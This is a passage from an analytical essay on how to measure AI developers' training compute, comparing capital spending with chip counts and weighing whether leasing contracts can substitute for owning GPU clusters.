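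Capex is a poor guide to any particular developer, as the accounts of Anthropic and SpaceX show. Owners also buy most of their chips for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers it covers together used less than half of the world's capacity.

The case for counting chips instead of money is that a model's training depends on the calculations performed, whatever they cost. When the rent on a B200 doubled in six weeks in 2026, the increase didn't make anyone's training runs larger. Counting chips also treats owners and renters alike, which neither dollar measure does.

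Chip counts are less exact than they look. The top of DeepMind's range is two and a half times the bottom, whereas a public company's bill is accurate to a fraction of a percent. Epoch AI also doesn't estimate how often the chips sit idle, and a count can't show whether the developer can afford to keep the machines for another year.

An estimate of the largest possible run should start from the number of chips, because delivery, networks and customers all limit that number. The bill can then be used to price the run and check the chip count. Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI came within 6% of each other, which makes both more credible. The two for Anthropic didn't match nearly as well, which is a reason to trust the Anthropic estimate less. Capex is more useful for forecasting, because cluster owners order chips well before a developer can train on them.

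### Can a contract replace ownership?

People who count bills or chips usually assume that it doesn't matter who owns the machines. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. A training run requires the use of the machines, not legal title to them.
2. A contract can guarantee that use until the run ends.
3. A contract can provide a suitable cluster as reliably as building one.
4. Ownership gives the developer nothing else of value.

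If all four are true, a contract can give a developer everything that ownership would.

Developers can train on machines they don't own. OpenAI did so with Astra-6 at Abilene. Even xAI, which is known for building its own data centers, trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The exit terms determine whether the developer can keep the machines until the run ends. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI comes close to guaranteeing this, but SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic don't for runs longer than 90 days. The premise is only that a contract *can* provide this guarantee, so one good contract is enough to support it. Bankruptcy is a risk for both renters and indebted owners.

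The claim about reliability is harder to defend. A contract can specify the site, the chips and the network, and OpenAI's lease in Milam County even gives the company control of the design. But if the supplier is late, the developer usually gets money or the right to cancel, and neither provides the compute it needed for training. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic could lose its SpaceX capacity before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives.

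The assumption that a leased cluster will be available on time is true when the cluster is already running and doubtful when the supplier still has to build it. An owned cluster can also be late, though its owner has more control over the response.

The last premise is false for most contracts. An owner with too little work can rent out its machines without asking a supplier, as SpaceX did in Memphis. Owners also keep the machines' remaining value. On a five-year depreciation schedule, the illustrative $5 billion cluster would be worth $2 billion after three years. A developer that had paid $7.9 billion to rent it for those three years would have no machines to sell.

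A contract could also provide these benefits by including a right to sublet the machines and an option to buy them cheaply at the end of the term. Accountants would probably classify such a contract as a finance lease. So the argument holds for contracts that are almost purchases, but for an ordinary cloud contract it holds only for a single run on machines that already work.
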